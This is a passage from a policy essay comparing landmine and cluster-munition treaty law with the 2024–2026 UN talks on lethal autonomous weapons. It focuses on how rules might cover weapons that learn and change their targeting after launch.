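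Other parts of the convention were easier to evade. It forbids laying contact mines off an enemy's coast with the sole aim of stopping commercial shipping, so a navy can avoid the ban by claiming a second aim. It also applies only to mines that explode on contact, so it did not cover Germany's magnetic mines of 1939. A treaty that defined autonomous weapons by today's learning methods could become outdated in the same way.

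For landmines, governments first tried restrictions. In 1980 they adopted a protocol on mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty negotiated through the UN to which they can add rules on particular weapons. They soon judged the protocol inadequate and strengthened it in 1996. The amended version sets two limits for antipersonnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter:

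- no more than 10% may fail to self-destruct within 30 days;
- no more than 1 in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days, once self-deactivation has had time to act.

If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may remain on the ground after a month, and up to 10 may still be dangerous after four months. These limits are generous. American forces used about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the Gulf War. At these rates, 11,800 could have failed to self-destruct and 118 could have stayed dangerous. The clearance company's undisputed finds in Kuwait would have been well below 11,800 even if each of the other six sectors had held as many.

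An army may use antipersonnel mines without these mechanisms only inside a marked and fenced area that its soldiers watch. The ICRC points out that the protocol also applies the ban on area bombardment to mines, because mines are dangerous in places where many civilians live.

Most governments decided that this was still not enough for antipersonnel mines. Canada led negotiations outside the CCW that in 1997 produced the Mine Ban Treaty, which forbids members to use, make, stockpile or transfer them. The ban depends on who sets off the explosion. The treaty defines an antipersonnel mine as one designed to explode from the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person. It therefore allows a Claymore that a soldier fires by hand but bans the same Claymore with a tripwire. Adding a timer or a more selective sensor does not make a mine legal if it is still designed to be set off by its victim.

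The 1996 protocol had applied to mines "primarily" designed to be set off by a person, so manufacturers could argue that a mine's main purpose was something else. The 1997 treaty dropped the word "primarily", but its members have long disagreed about whether it covers anti-vehicle mines sensitive enough for a person to set off.

The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have all accepted the amended protocol, but none has joined the stricter Mine Ban Treaty.

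The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which governments adopted in 2008, bans bombs and shells that scatter small explosives over an area. It exempts some that contain fewer than ten explosives, but only if each one can detect and engage a single target object and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation. Under this treaty, a weapon's ability to find its own target helps to make it legal, because the alternative is to scatter explosives blindly.

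### The withdrawals and Ukraine

Five countries have left the Mine Ban Treaty since late December 2025. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect on December 27, 2025, Finland's on January 10, 2026, and Poland's on February 20. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty and has mined large parts of Ukraine. Their governments argued that they could not safely give up a weapon that a likely invader would use against them.

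Leaving the treaty is legally harder for Ukraine because it is at war. A member can normally leave six months after giving notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. President Zelenskyy signed a decree on withdrawal in June 2025. Because this rule would have delayed the exit, Ukraine told the UN in July that it was suspending the treaty's operation instead.

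The treaty does not provide for suspension, and its rule on wartime withdrawal would mean little if a member could suspend its obligations instead. Ukraine can argue that its invader has no such obligations. This is a strong political argument, but the text of the treaty supports Ukraine's critics, because its drafters considered wartime and decided that members should stay bound.

The ICRC writes that military powers have been reluctant to give up mines before their potential adversaries do, and that this has held back the elimination of mines. A ban on learning weapons would face the same pressure if one side in a war believed the other was using them. That belief would be harder to check, because soldiers can dig up a mine and identify it, but a wrecked drone may not show whether its network was still learning.

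### What mine law offers for weapons that learn

The ICRC borrows from mine law in its proposals for autonomous weapons. If users cannot supervise such a weapon and switch it off in time, it would need an effective way to destroy or neutralise itself, with self-deactivation as a backup. The ICRC would also limit how long and over what area the weapon operates, and how many times it can strike.

Time limits could help even more with a learning weapon than with a mine. Take the earlier drone whose chance of striking a bus rises from 1% to 20% in an hour, and suppose that the rise is steady and that the drone meets a bus every ten minutes. The average chance over the hour is 10.5%, so the expected number of buses hit is

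6 × 0.105 = 0.63.

In the first ten minutes the drone meets one bus, and the chance averages about 2.6%, so the expected number is 0.026. Cutting the flight to a sixth of its length reduces the harm to about a twenty-fourth. A mine's trigger does not change, so a sixth of the time brings roughly a sixth of the danger.

This works only if the drone discards what it learned before it flies again. If it keeps its revised weights, six ten-minute flights are as dangerous as one hour-long flight. If it returns to the original network each time, the expected number for all six flights is about 0.16. An automatic reset to the version that reviewers approved would therefore be a useful counterpart to self-deactivation. The reset would have to be separate from the part of the program that learns, just as a mine's battery runs down regardless of what the mine has sensed.

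Fences and minefield maps are less useful for drones, because a drone can leave the area where it was launched. A fixed boundary in its navigation software could partly replace them, if jamming did not cause errors in the drone's calculated position.

The trigger test in the Mine Ban Treaty offers a clear rule against weapons that target people, but it is less suited to learning weapons because it depends on what designers intended. An inspector can measure the trigger of a mine designed for trucks. A drone designed for trucks could learn to accept people as targets after launch, without being designed to. A rule that covered only weapons "designed" to target people might miss this drone, so the rule would also have to cover what the weapon does in use.

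Governments could instead ban weapons by their effects. A 1980 protocol forbids weapons whose main effect is to injure people with fragments that X-rays cannot detect, whatever the fragments are made of. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects is also based on effects. It would apply to such weapons whether they used a learning drone, a swarm or a method not yet invented, but not to a learning weapon whose behaviour stayed within known limits.

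But a surgeon can check whether a fragment shows up on an X-ray, whereas predictability is a matter of degree and has no comparable test. If a weapon makes the right choice 99% of the time but nobody can tell when it will make the wrong one, a manufacturer might call it predictable and a critic might call it unpredictable.

The ICRC argues that the most successful bans came before armies had used the weapon, citing the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 on certain exploding bullets and the 1995 protocol on lasers designed to blind people permanently. Weapons that armies already hold by the million, such as mines, are much harder to ban. No army is known to have used a learning weapon of this kind, so governments could still ban them early.

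However, early bans may have worked partly because armies did not much want the weapons. They may want weapons that learn more, since France predicted that autonomous weapons would need to learn. A ban would also be hard to verify. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty can count the mines in a warehouse and watch them being destroyed, but a software update could turn a trained drone into a learning one after the inspectors had left.

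### The Geneva talks

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) spent 2024 to 2026 drafting "elements of an instrument", a phrase that left open whether the result would be a treaty. UNODA lists two five-day sessions in 2026. The group adopted its final report by consensus at the end of the second, on September 4, according to a UN transcript of its chair's remarks to a later preparatory meeting.

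The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a December draft, gave a broad working definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counted if a person had set its target parameters, or if people used it in a way that killed nobody.

Lundgren and Wood quote the definition the group agreed in 2026, which covers systems capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". They object that even this is too broad, because a weapon built to shoot down missiles can kill people with falling debris.

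Neither version requires the weapon to learn. A mine might qualify, since the person who sets its trigger weight only sets the parameters. But a government that wanted to exclude mines could argue that a pressure plate does not "identify" anything, and CCW members already have a protocol for mines.

States agreed on the report but disagreed about its purpose. Türkiye said that the references to human control and judgement created no new legal standards and did not require constant human control, according to another UN transcript. It also opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding treaty.

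Many other governments wanted that. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, 66 of them members of the CCW. By November the count was 98, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The two counts may not measure the same thing, because JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the 98 as either supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

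The decision was left to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva in November 2026. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, describes two timetables proposed the month before. A group of seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

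At the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covered autonomous weapons. The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. The conference ended on November 21 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

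Instead, the members gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an international instrument. The group is to recommend either a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, and the members postponed that choice until the group has finished drafting.

Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) called the agreement watered down. The Swiss view has some merit, since the group's task is now to produce an instrument rather than just its elements. But a single government can still prevent the result from becoming law in 2028.

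Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the CCW, as supporters of the landmine ban did in 1997, so that no country would have a veto. The rules would probably be stricter, but the United States and Russia would probably not join.

### Whether the draft rules cover weapons that change in use

In their 2018 report, the experts called for further study of weapons that learn without external training data. In 2019 they listed "self-adaption" and the ability to modify goals among the possible characteristics of autonomous weapons. By 2026 the emphasis had moved to predictability.

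The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains the main provisions in the group's July draft report. The draft would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as the law of armed conflict requires. The weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets would have to be adequately predictable and reliable, and armies would have to test it in realistic and varied conditions. The draft would also require traceability and explainability.

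The provisions that the ICRC singles out do not mention learning, but they would still restrict a learning weapon through its effects. A drone whose response to a bus could drift from 1% to 20% would have trouble meeting them, while a weapon that learned only within tested limits might meet them. If traceability meant keeping a record of every version of the network, investigators could find out which rule the weapon was following when it struck.

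The ICRC reads existing law as already imposing most of these duties, and the word "adequately" lets each government set its own standard. The text would cover what a drone learns after its tests only if it required the weapon to remain predictable until the moment of the strike, or required a new review after any change to its target profile.

The ICRC objected mainly to other omissions in the July draft. The draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people, and it dropped an earlier provision that limited targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC wanted this limit back because an object such as a bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers in the morning and a civilian vehicle by the afternoon.

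It also proposed banning any autonomous weapon triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, a phrase from the Mine Ban Treaty. The ban would cover weapons "designed or used" this way and any target profile that represents a person. It might therefore apply to a drone that began to target people after launch, though lawyers could dispute whether its users had "used" it that way if they had not foreseen the change.
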